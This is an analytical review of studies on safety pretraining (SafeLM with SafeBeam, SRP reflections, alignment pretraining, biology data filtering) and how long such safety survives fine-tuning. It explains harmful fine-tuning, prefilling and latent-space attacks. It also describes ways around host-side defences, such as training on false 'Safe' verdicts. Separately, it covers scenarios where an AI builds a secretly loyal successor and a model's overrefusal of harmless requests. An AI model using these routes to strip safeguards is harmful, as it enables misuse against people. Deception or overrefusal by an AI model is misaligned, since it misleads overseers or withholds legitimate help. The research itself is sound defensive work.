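SafeBeam only works if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. A company that hosts SafeLM could apply it to every customer's fine-tuned version. But someone who downloads the weights can use ordinary decoding, so for open weights the relevant results are those without SafeBeam.

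### From 0.7% to 23.0%

For comparison, Maini and colleagues pretrained a model of the same architecture on the raw data. They gave all their models nearly the same instruction tuning and safety post-training, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. (The post-training differed in one way: models with harmfulness tags also saw some tagged examples, so that they would keep using the tag correctly.) These are the average attack success rates at each stage:

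| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The abstract of the conference paper by Maini and colleagues gives the main result as a fall in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4% "on standard LLM safety benchmarks". Both figures are from after the GSM8K fine-tuning, and the lower one (8.3% in the paper's chart) requires SafeBeam. Before that fine-tuning, even the ordinary model had an ASR of only 1.6%, so the result does not mean that safety pretraining made a finished chat model much safer, as a reader of the abstract might assume. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining lowered the ASR after fine-tuning from 38.8% to 23.0%, or 15.8 points. The remaining 14.7 points depend on SafeBeam.

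The paper's comparison of base models has the same problem. It puts the ordinary model's ASR at four times the safety-pretrained model's (44% versus 11%), but the 11% also requires SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the ordinary model's ASR was about one and a half times the safety-pretrained model's.

Maini and colleagues misdescribe the effect of fine-tuning. They say that every model's attack success rate (ASR) was near zero after post-training, which agrees with their chart. But they also say that fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's ASR, when it rose about 24-fold, from 1.6% to 38.8%. They call SafeLM's increase marginal, yet with ordinary decoding it was 22.3 percentage points, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary model. Safety pretraining therefore prevented about 40% of the rise. This is a real benefit, but SafeLM still lost most of its safety, since it gave harmful answers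 to nearly a quarter of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

As elasticity predicts, all three final rates are a little below those of the corresponding base models: 38.8% versus 44.1%, 23.0% versus 28.8%, and 8.3% versus 11.6%.

Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers rewrote the harmful requests as unfinished texts for them to complete. The similar percentages therefore come from two different tests and could be a coincidence. The experiment also measured ASR after only one amount of fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the rates had levelled off or would have kept rising past those of the base models.

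Several of the same researchers later ran more tests on GSM8K for *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Their standard decoding method is top-k, which picks each token at random from the k most probable, and they report the spread in ASR over five random seeds. SafeBeam's results have no spread because it is deterministic. The seeds therefore seem to affect only decoding, not training. If so, the spread doesn't show how much ASR would change if someone repeated the pretraining or fine-tuning.

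### Which of the data made the difference

Maini and colleagues started with only the documents that scored 0, then added their other types of data one at a time, and measured ASR after GSM8K fine-tuning at each stage.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rephrased documents | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
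| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% (chart) or 20.0% (text) | −2.1 or −5.1 points |

The paper's chart gives 23.0% for the last row, the same as SafeLM's ASR in the main experiment, but its text gives 20.0%. According to the text, moral education brought the largest gain, but with either value, rephrasing lowered ASR the most, followed by the refusal dialogues.

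Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. If the benchmarks were the same size as in Shang and colleagues' version of the test, and the researchers averaged them with equal weight, each ASR in the table would have a standard error of about 2 points. The 2.1-point gain from moral education could easily be noise. The 10.2-point gain from rephrasing is much less likely to be, although each row may represent only one trained model.

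Surprisingly, the model trained only on the safest documents did worse than the one trained on raw data. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. But this model, like the others, saw harmful requests during post-training, and the 5-point difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error. A more cautious reading is that removing unsafe documents didn't help. This finding may not apply to removing one specific body of dangerous knowledge, because the filter here removed everything from mild swearing upwards.

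If safety depends on the first few tokens of an answer, refusal dialogues should be less useful than material that affects whole answers. The rephrased documents, which contain explanations instead of refusals, did produce the largest improvement in the table, but adding refusal dialogues lowered ASR by a further 8.5 points. The corpus already contained the rephrased documents at that stage, so the result doesn't show what refusals would achieve alone.

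A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything. To check for this, Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests about controversial or harmful-sounding topics and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was helpful. They found that safety pretraining didn't make the model refuse more of these requests, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in such refusals. Blanket refusal is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for SafeLM's lower ASR.

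### Eight harmful answers out of 990

Shang and colleagues compared the public version of SafeLM with SmolLM2, the standard model with the same architecture, after giving SmolLM2 the same safety post-training. They fine-tuned both for one epoch on GSM8K, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They used the HarmBench classifier to evaluate the answers, as Maini and colleagues had.

| Benchmark | SafeLM, before | SafeLM, after | Post-trained SmolLM2, before | Post-trained SmolLM2, after |
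|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.62% | 2.19% | 3.12% | 15.00% |
| TDC | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 20.00% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.00% | 1.00% | 5.00% | 17.00% |
| AdvBench | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.19% | 4.62% |
| Average | 0.16% | 0.80% | 2.58% | 14.16% |

The percentages are consistent with four benchmarks of 320, 50, 100 and 520 requests, or 990 in total. If those sizes are right, SafeLM gave two harmful answers before the fine-tuning and eight after it, while the baseline went from 17 to 99. The average ASR rose by 0.64 percentage points for SafeLM and 11.58 for the baseline.

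SafeLM did much better here than in the original experiment. The baseline's final ASR was nearly 18 times SafeLM's, whereas the ordinary model's was 1.7 times SafeLM's in the original. It is reassuring that an independent team found a difference in the same direction, but SafeLM's ASRs of 0.80% and 23.0% are so far apart that at least one important condition must have changed.

The amount of fine-tuning could be one such condition. Maini and colleagues describe theirs only as "a round" of supervised training, without the learning rate or number of epochs. If they trained for longer or at a higher learning rate, all of their models would probably have lost more safety. The baselines' final ASRs fit this explanation (38.8% in the first experiment and 14.16% in the second), but the comparison is only suggestive because the baselines are different models.

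The decoding method may also matter. Shang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of "I" as the first word of a refusal from 99% to 60%, greedy decoding will still begin with "I" every time, but random sampling will begin with something else in 40% of answers. Greedy decoding can hide a lot of damage until a harmful opening becomes more probable than a refusal. If the original experiment used top-k decoding, as the follow-up study did, it would have detected damage that Shang and colleagues' experiment missed.

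Shang and colleagues didn't use SafeBeam, so it can't explain SafeLM's better result. The model they tested may not have learned the harmfulness tag, since locuslab's description of the released model mentions scoring, rephrasing and refusal training, but not tags. The 0.80% is most naturally compared with the original 23.0% rather than the 8.3%.

### Is SafeLM durable, or just weak?

SafeLM is much less capable than the SmolLM2 baseline. It scored 26.56% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while the baseline scored 49.55%. This complicates the comparison because a weak model may fail to produce a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse. Under the HarmBench classifier's instructions, vague or very short answers don't count as harmful, and a request for code must be answered with actual code. A few muddled sentences about malware would therefore be classified as not harmful.

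However, Maini and colleagues found almost no loss of ability from safety pretraining. The table shows both sets of results alongside the scores expected from guessing.

| Benchmark | Guessing | SafeLM (Shang) | SmolLM2 baseline (Shang) | Safety data (Maini) | Raw data (Maini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 26.56% | 49.55% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 21.13% | 45.78% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
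| GSM8K | about 0% | 5.31% | 31.77% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 56.67% | 64.88% | 60.6% | 57.5% |

The two studies agree about SafeLM and differ only in what they compare it with. The raw-data model was also close to guessing on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so the safety data could not have lowered scores much on either test. The safety data still made little difference on tests where the raw-data model did well. Scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were 76.0% with raw data and 76.4% with the safety data. Across all nine benchmarks, the averages were 42.8% and 42.9%. The clearest exception is GSM8K, where the score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

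The large gap in Shang and colleagues' results is thus mostly between SmolLM2 and any model that Maini and colleagues trained, with or without safety data. SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, some 18 times SafeLM's 600 billion. SafeLM's much shorter pretraining explains most of its lower ability, though Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may have lowered it.

The raw-data model is the best evidence that SafeLM isn't safe merely because it is weak. That model scored only 27.4% on MMLU, yet after fine-tuning it gave harmful answers to 38.8% of the requests. A model can evidently be close to guessing on MMLU and still give answers that the HarmBench classifier counts as harmful. Shang and colleagues also trained more capable models to imitate SafeLM's predictions, and some of these gained part of its durability while keeping their own higher MMLU scores.

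SmolLM2's longer pretraining might also make it a poor baseline. Ji and colleagues found that models with more pretraining lost their safety training more quickly. If this applies here, SmolLM2 may have lost more safety than SafeLM partly because it was pretrained on much more text, regardless of what the text contained. A fair comparison would need an ordinary model pretrained on 600 billion tokens, like the one in the original study, and fine-tuned with the new study's settings.

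It would also help to know how much arithmetic each model learned, but Shang and colleagues report GSM8K scores only from before the fine-tuning, when the baseline scored 31.77% and SafeLM 5.31%. SafeLM had more to learn, so its training loss may have been higher and its updates larger, which would make its low final ASR more impressive. But if SafeLM was too weak to learn much from the problems, its low ASR would be less useful for predicting what happens when someone successfully fine-tunes it for a new task.

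For now, the original experiment gives the better estimate of what the safety data contributed, because its models differ in little else. The estimated benefit is 15.8 points of ASR after fine-tuning. The newer experiment shows that a publicly available safety-pretrained model can lose almost no safety after an epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K, but its difference from SmolLM2 may not be due entirely to safety pretraining.

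### A longer test on larger models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of safety: what an AI does when it could deceive people, gain power or avoid a shutdown. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added 5.5 billion tokens (about 1% of its training data) of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces such a choice and behaves well.

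The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor, and can make it either faithful to the goals in the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current model's values. The misalignment rate is the percentage of scenarios in which a model picks the bad option. The researchers varied the order of the options and the wording of the prompt so that a preference for the first answer wouldn't affect the result.

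The synthetic documents lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. They describe situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, so the model could have been recalling the documents. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions without such documents. Removing text about AI from the ordinary corpus lowered the two rates less, to 31% and 22%.

Most of this difference survived post-training, which was already a long test of whether this kind of safety lasts. Tice and colleagues trained every model on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two epochs), and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Only about 7% of the conversations concerned safety, and those mostly dealt with misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI. Afterwards, with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the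 misalignment rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained with the added documents.

Tice and colleagues then continued training on harmless data, and misalignment rates did not change. The data contained about 728 million tokens in 1.86 million conversations, around 700 times as much text as an epoch of GSM8K.

The models in this study are also better matched than SafeLM and SmolLM2. After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests of general ability, and the model with the added documents averaged 45%. On MMLU, they scored 53% and 51%. Both models scored well above chance, so a general lack of ability can't account for the lower misalignment rate. Pretraining is expensive, though, and the study includes only one model of each kind.

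However, picking an option in a scenario is very different from refusing a harmful request. A model could choose the honest action in every scenario and still write malware when asked. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning ordinary chat models changes the opening words of a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from those words. The scenarios can't detect this failure because a multiple-choice answer has no such opening. Tice and colleagues describe their scenarios as simplistic and say that they measure what a model is inclined to do, not what it would carry out. The unchanged rates show that one kind of pretrained disposition can survive a large amount of harmless training, but they don't measure ASR.

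They also provide only limited evidence about elasticity, which should pull a model back towards its behaviour before post-training. The model with the added documents had a misalignment rate of about 9% both before and after post-training, so elasticity would also predict no change. The ordinary model is a better test, because elasticity should have moved its rate from 34% back towards 45%. A rate that stays at 34% through 728 million tokens counts against the theory, though some of that 11-point difference may come from the system prompt rather than post-training.

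The models in Maini and colleagues' SafeLM study seemed to revert more, each ending up near the ASR of its base model. One possible reason is that post-training accounted for more of their safety. It lowered the ordinary model's ASR from 44.1% to 1.6%, and one round of fine-tuning on arithmetic reversed nearly all of that drop. In Tice and colleagues' best model, post-training contributed almost nothing to the low misalignment rate, so there was little for later training to reverse.

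## How well does it survive fine-tuning on harmful data?

Enough harmful fine-tuning makes safety-pretrained models unsafe too, at least at 1.7 billion parameters, the size researchers have tested. How much it takes is less clear, because two experiments on SafeLM had very different results. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM and an ordinary post-trained model on 330 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 75% for both. When Shang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on math problems mixed with nearly 3,000 harmful examples, its ASR reached only 40.8%. SRP, the method Li and colleagues developed, kept ASR at 7% with help from the company hosting the model, but ASR rose to 79.5% without it.

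### A verdict after every hundred words

Deleting or rewriting unsafe text may not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. SRP therefore leaves the pretraining text as it is and adds comments on its safety. Li and colleagues prepare each document as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences, and join neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words. Cut any sentence that is longer than that.
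2. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety classifier, judge each segment.
3. Write the verdict after the segment, between two markers that open and close a "reflection". The verdict is either "Safe", or "Unsafe" followed by a category such as violence.
4. After each "Unsafe" verdict, add the end-of-text token, which makes a model stop when it produces it.
5. Put the segments back together in their original order.

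A model pretrained on these documents learns to predict the verdicts along with the words. If it later starts to write something unsafe, it should produce an "Unsafe" verdict at the end of the segment, then the end-of-text token, and stop. SafeLM's harmfulness tags appear at random places in unsafe passages, so a tag can come before the words it should flag. The model needs SafeBeam to make good use of these tags, while SRP works with ordinary decoding.

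The instruction data has to follow the same format. Li and colleagues put a verdict on the user's request at the start of every example response and added another verdict after each segment. The finished model should therefore produce a verdict on a request before answering it, and on each segment of its answer as it writes.

Without this step, the verdicts in the pretraining data did not protect the model against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. A model that had seen verdicts only in pretraining complied 65.5% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a model that had never seen any. A model that had seen verdicts in both stages complied 7.5% of the time.

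The verdicts can be useful without being perfect. On a combined set of safety benchmarks, the classifier that labelled the training data caught 91.3% of unsafe responses and correctly passed 96.4% of safe ones. The finished SRP model caught about the same share of unsafe responses, 91.2%. SRP reduced general ability only slightly, with the model averaging 46.8% on six tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 47.6% for the same model without verdicts.

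The spacing of the verdicts matters more. In a smaller experiment with 360-million-parameter models, the prefilling attack succeeded 21.2% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39.4% of the time with one every 300. This experiment tested only attacks that don't change the weights, so it is unknown whether closer verdicts help against fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on 330 harmful pairs

Li and colleagues compared three models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the SRP model and its post-trained baseline themselves, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text and the same instruction data, which included two safety datasets. The verdicts are the only intended difference between these two models. The third model, the public version of SafeLM, had a different corpus, more pretraining and its own post-training. Before any attack, all three models almost never gave harmful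 answers to plainly worded harmful requests.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model for several epochs, using GSM8K as the harmless data and the 330 pairs in Harmful HEx-PHI as the harmful data. They tested the results on DirectHarm4, a separate collection of harmful requests, so that a model couldn't do badly just by repeating memorised answers. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each response complied with the request. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which is consistent with a test of 400 requests.

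After fine-tuning on the harmful pairs, the baseline and SafeLM both had an ASR above 75%, or more than 300 harmful answers out of 400. SafeLM's ASR was still above 60% with SafeBeam. The SRP model's ASR was 7.00%, or 28 harmful answers, and it stayed low as the amount of harmful training increased. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the SRP model's ASR was 0.00%.

The baseline's result is roughly what one would expect from earlier work, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat, a larger model with much more safety training, reached 87.9% after six updates on 100 harmful examples. SafeLM's result is more surprising because its pretraining contained so much safety data.

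The prefilling attack suggests why that didn't help more. When the start of a harmful answer was already written for it, SafeLM complied with 60.9% of requests, hardly less than the baseline's 64.2%. Its safety seems to depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answers, which are the tokens that harmful fine-tuning changes first. Maini and colleagues had hoped that including refusals and moral explanations throughout pretraining would make the model's safety go deeper than that.

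SafeBeam may have been at a disadvantage in this test because the public version of SafeLM may never have learned the harmfulness tag. If so, an ASR above 60% doesn't show how well SafeBeam would work on a model that had learned the tag.

Elasticity alone can't explain these results. It would pull SafeLM back towards its base model, which had an ASR of 28.8% in the original study, but fine-tuning on harmful pairs raised SafeLM's ASR far above that. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap is so large that the model must have learned to comply from the new examples. Safe pretraining might slow this kind of learning, but nothing in the theory suggests that it would prevent it.

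### What the host has to control

The SRP model's low rates depend on two measures that only a company hosting the model can enforce. Li and colleagues designed it for use by such a company.

One defense is to mix about 30 samples of the model's original instruction data into the customer's upload. They make up 8.3% of the examples when the upload is the 330 harmful pairs, but only 0.4% when it is GSM8K. The researchers did the same for the baseline and SafeLM, using samples from each model's own data. The samples probably help SRP more, because every one of its samples contains verdicts, even those that answer ordinary questions. In the baseline's data, only refusals teach the model anything about refusing, and a random draw of 30 would contain few of them.

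The other measure applies only to SRP. The host fine-tunes the model with a standard chat template (the fixed text around each user message). When the model answers, the host uses a different template, which ends with the marker that opens a reflection. The model has to continue from that marker, and the natural continuation is a verdict on the user's request. This requires no extra computation.

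A simple formula shows why the template matters so much. Let r be the proportion of harmful requests on which the model begins with a verdict, and m the proportion of those verdicts that are wrongly "Safe". Let c be the rate at which the model complies when it skips the verdict, and c′ the rate at which it complies after a "Safe" one. If an "Unsafe" verdict always prevents a harmful answer, then

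ASR = (1 − r) × c + r × m × c′

Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowers r, because none of the answers in that data begin with a verdict. It has much less effect on m, because the loss covers only tokens in the training answers, and without reflections in the data, none of those tokens follow the opening marker. The model's judgement can still change as a side effect of other updates, but nothing trains it directly to call a harmful request safe.

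The template sets r to 1, which removes the first term. The ASR is then m × c′, so an ASR of 7.00% means the model wrongly judged at least 7% of requests safe. Without the template, r can fall towards zero, and the ASR then approaches c. An SRP model that skips its verdicts is presumably about as compliant as any other model after the same harmful training.

The results without the two measures fit this account:

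| Fine-tuning data | SRP's ASR with both measures | SRP's ASR with neither |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful HEx-PHI | 7.00% | 79.50% |

Without either measure, SRP ended up in the same range as the baseline and SafeLM after harmful fine-tuning. The comparison slightly favours those two because they still had their 30 samples mixed in, but it gives no sign that SRP protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone with the weights can leave out the samples, use any template, or block the model from producing the opening marker. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call robustness to open-source fine-tuning an unsolved problem.

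The rise to 20.75% after fine-tuning on GSM8K is a slightly misleading measure of what harmless data does. Arithmetic has nothing to do with safety for most models, but every GSM8K solution is an example of answering without a verdict, so it directly trains an SRP model to stop giving the verdicts that keep it safe. The first token of each solution should also produce a large loss, since the model assigns a high probability to opening a reflection there. SRP's verdicts continue throughout an answer, but whether the model gives them still depends on a few specific tokens, which is the same weakness that makes ordinary refusals fragile.

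Results from a variant of SRP also suggest that resistance to jailbreaks is a poor guide to resistance to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues added a short hint to each reflection, describing how the text would continue. The model was extremely hard to attack through its prompt, and the prefilling attack succeeded only 0.30% of the time. But after fine-tuning on GSM8K without reflections, its ASR rose from 0.00% to 33.50%, which is worse than plain SRP.

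Because the researchers removed both measures together, the results don't show how much each contributes. The formula suggests that most of the effect comes from the template, but the 30 samples also help keep the verdicts accurate. A host would want to know the split because the template is free, but the samples change what a customer has paid for.

Even for a hosted model, the 7% may be optimistic. The harmful pairs contained no verdicts, so the attack did not target the model's judgement. A customer who knew about SRP could raise m by starting each harmful answer in the training data with a false "Safe" verdict. The host could strip the markers from uploaded data, but the customer might then look for another way to teach the model that harmful requests are safe.

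A host with this much control could also run a separate classifier on every request and answer. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, which produced SRP's labels, has only 600 million parameters, and a customer's fine-tuning can't affect it. SRP avoids running a second model, and its verdicts can stop an answer partway through. But for a hosted service, the most informative comparison would be between SRP and an ordinary model with such a classifier, rather than an ordinary model alone.

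### Replacing arithmetic with harmful answers

Shang and colleagues tested SafeLM without any such help from a host. They also varied the amount of harmful data by replacing different shares of GSM8K with unsafe BeaverTails pairs. They then asked each model 500 other unsafe BeaverTails questions and used BeaverTails' moderation model to judge the answers.

The table below converts the shares into numbers of examples, based on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. It also includes a third model (the "imitator"), an ordinary SmolLM2 trained after pretraining to imitate SafeLM's predictions.

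| Model | Unsafe share | Unsafe examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained SmolLM2 | 0% | 0 | 38.4% |
| Imitator | 0% | 0 | 21.4% |
| Post-trained SmolLM2 | 10% | 747 | 57.4% |
| Imitator | 10% | 747 | 51.0% |
| SafeLM | 20% | 1,495 | 23.2% |
| SafeLM | 40% | 2,989 | 40.8% |

SafeLM was safer after training on 1,495 unsafe examples than the post-trained baseline was after training on none. It took nearly 3,000 unsafe examples to make SafeLM about as unsafe as the baseline became after training on arithmetic alone. The difference between 40.8% and 38.4% is 12 answers out of 500, which is well within chance. If this result holds up, it is the strongest evidence so far that a safety-pretrained model can withstand harmful data without help from a host.

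The protection is still limited. As the unsafe share of the fine-tuning data rose from 20% to 40%, SafeLM's ASR rose by 17.6 points, or about 1.2 points for every 100 additional unsafe examples, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker fine-tuning a model with public weights wouldn't need to include any arithmetic. The mixtures are more relevant to a hosted service, where a customer might hide harmful examples among harmless ones to get past a filter, or upload a large dataset without knowing that some of it is harmful.

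Unsafe examples also affected more of the updates than their share of the data suggests. With a batch size of 4, about 34% of updates included at least one unsafe example when the share was 10%, 59% when it was 20%, and 87% when it was 40%. The loss averages over answer tokens rather than examples, so an unsafe answer longer than a typical GSM8K solution would carry more weight.

These rates are ASRs after fine-tuning, not increases in ASR. Shang and colleagues treat fine-tuning on GSM8K alone as the starting point, and the baseline may already have given unsafe answers to some BeaverTails questions before that. Its ASR before fine-tuning was only 2.58% on the four benchmarks in their main experiment, but those benchmarks and their judge produced much lower rates in general. The baseline's 38.4% may therefore partly reflect how safe it was before fine-tuning, as well as how well that safety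 lasted.

Unlike SafeLM, the imitator is about as capable as SmolLM2, so it helps to separate safety from general ability. With no unsafe data, its ASR was 17 points lower than the baseline's, a gap that lower capability can't explain. The gap shrank to 6.4 points with 10% unsafe data, and from 20% upwards the two models were about equally unsafe. SafeLM's ASR was still much lower than both models' at 20% and above. Safety learned in pretraining may be harder to remove than safety learned by imitation, or SafeLM's lower capability may explain more of its low ASR than the other tests suggest.

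### Why did SafeLM do so much better in one experiment?

The two experiments on SafeLM differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 330 | 1,495 or 2,989 |
| Other examples | about 30, from SafeLM's instruction data | 5,978 or 4,484, from GSM8K |
| Epochs | several | one |
| Test | DirectHarm4 | 500 BeaverTails questions |
| Judge | GPT-5.4-mini | BeaverTails moderation model |
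| SafeLM's ASR | above 75% | 23.2% or 40.8% |

The number of harmful examples can't explain the gap, because SafeLM had the lower ASR in the experiment with more of them. Repetition narrows the difference in exposure. Five epochs of 330 examples would be 1,650 exposures, slightly more than one epoch at a 20% share, and ten epochs would be 3,300. A model also fits examples more closely when it is trained on them repeatedly.

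The share of harmful data is a more plausible explanation. In the HEx-PHI experiment, about 92% of the examples were harmful, so nearly every update pushed the model towards compliance. In the BeaverTails experiment, most of the data was still arithmetic even at the highest dose of harmful data reported for SafeLM. Shang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that keeps each step roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size. Arithmetic examples would therefore take up part of each step and leave less of it for the harmful examples.

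The learning rate could matter just as much. Shang and colleagues used 0.00001 for their GSM8K fine-tuning, which is low for a model this small. Li and colleagues used 0.0005 for their instruction tuning, fifty times as high, though with much larger batches. If Li and colleagues' attack used a similar rate, each update could have done far more damage.

The choice of test questions makes the gap harder to explain. Training on BeaverTails pairs and testing on BeaverTails questions should favour the attacker, because the model practises on the kind of request it will later receive. The HEx-PHI experiment tested models on a different collection, DirectHarm4. On this basis alone, SafeLM should have done worse on BeaverTails than on DirectHarm4.

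The judges probably account for some of the difference. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to count vague compliance as harmful, along with any discussion of the harmful act that lacked a firm refusal. Under those rules, a small model can fail without giving any real help. One of their examples of a successful attack on the SRP model is an answer that mixes empty generalities with safety advice. SafeLM, with its limited abilities, might often produce answers like this after harmful fine-tuning. It is unclear whether BeaverTails' moderation model would also count them as harmful. That model doesn't seem especially lenient, since the baseline's ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K was much higher on the test it judged than on the four benchmarks.

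The two experiments also used different baselines. The HEx-PHI baseline, which Li and colleagues trained, had much less pretraining than SafeLM, while the BeaverTails baseline, SmolLM2, had much more. If more pretraining makes safety training easier to undo, the HEx-PHI comparison is biased against SafeLM and the BeaverTails comparison is biased in its favour. But the difference in baselines can't explain why SafeLM's own ASR was above 75% in one experiment and 40.8% or less in the other.

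SafeLM may start with a stronger tendency to refuse, which a mild attack reduces only partly and a severe one overcomes. Li and colleagues found that it refuses too much. GPT-5.4-mini rated 88.7% of SafeLM's answers to 300 ordinary instructions as helpful, compared with 93.7% for the baseline and 96.0% for SRP. SafeLM declined to help with an advertisement for diapers and to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare. The original study had found no increase in refusals of harmless requests, though it used different requests. A model with a stronger tendency to refuse would need more training before it began to comply, even if its refusals were as shallow as any other model's. That would fit both SafeLM's high ASR under the prefilling attack and its low ASR after fine-tuning on the BeaverTails mixtures.

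This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it. SafeLM and the baseline both ended up with an ASR above 75%, but SafeLM may have taken longer to get there. The most useful next experiment would take SafeLM and an ordinary model with the same 600 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tune both on the same 330 pairs at a low and a high learning rate, and have both judges score the answers after every few updates. It would also be worth repeating with larger models. Li and colleagues trained SRP models with up to 4 billion parameters, but their comparisons across sizes cover prompt attacks and recognising unsafe text, not fine-tuning.

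## How long does removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining hold?

Removing a dangerous subject from the pretraining data can protect a model for thousands of fine-tuning steps, far longer than refusals usually last. In the longest test, models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing biology, while six steps undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. But these step counts measure different things, and by another definition of recovery a filtered model catches up after about 100,000 tokens. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt.

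### A blocklist of 6,178 terms

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model that knows ordinary biology but not the parts most relevant to biological weapons. They collected scientific papers on subjects such as dangerous viruses and used Llama 3.3 70B, a large model from Meta, to list the technical terms in them. They then dropped terms that were also common in other biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

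Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in midtraining. Their weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way, but in midtraining it removed only the suspect documents that a small classifier also flagged, about 5% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

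The blocklist errs toward removing too much. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the papers it was meant to catch, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "antimicrobial surfaces", so a model trained on the strongly filtered data also misses a lot of harmless biology.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They skipped instruction tuning, so these are base models with no refusal training for fine-tuning to undo. Filtering barely affected general ability. The unfiltered model scored 45.70% on MMLU, and the weakly filtered one scored 44.74%.

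To measure dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The answers are easy to guess without knowing the biology (always picking the longest one scores 46%), so the researchers discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. This left 868 questions.

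| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 questions without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 33.87% |

Guessing scores 25%, so on the harder set filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining half may be skill at multiple-choice tests. To rule that skill out, the researchers also ran a cloze test on 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. For each possible answer a with n tokens, they computed

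score(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. The unfiltered model got 36.34% on this test, while the filtered models were at about the level of chance.

Even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge compared with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 46.28% on the same cloze test. There was therefore fairly little for the filter to keep out or for an attacker to put back.

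### Ten thousand steps on the missing papers

The attackers in this experiment trained each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues added safeguards to the unfiltered model after pretraining. One was circuit breaking, which trains a low-rank correction that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text while preserving them on harmless text. Another version added latent adversarial training, which also trains the model against deliberate disturbances to its activations.

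The filtered models relearned the biology more slowly than any of the models with these safeguards, and the researchers estimate that they lasted over ten times as long. The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure is not a measured breaking point. Most earlier attacks of this kind had stopped within 3,000 steps.

On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted one form of tampering, the latent-space attack, better than filtering did. In this attack, the attacker alters the model's activations while it processes the question, without changing the weights. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but filtering again did best on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack led the models to use tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would explain why it worked on only one of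 the tests.

The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by adding false biology to midtraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the dangerous papers with wrong organisms, numbers and procedures, in the hope that a model trained on false information would be harder to teach the correct information than one trained without the papers. This had no convincing benefit, and the false papers often raised the models' test scores, possibly because they made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

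O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't a lot, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect obtaining the data to be harder. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. That figure includes writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, so it probably overstates the cost of collecting the papers.

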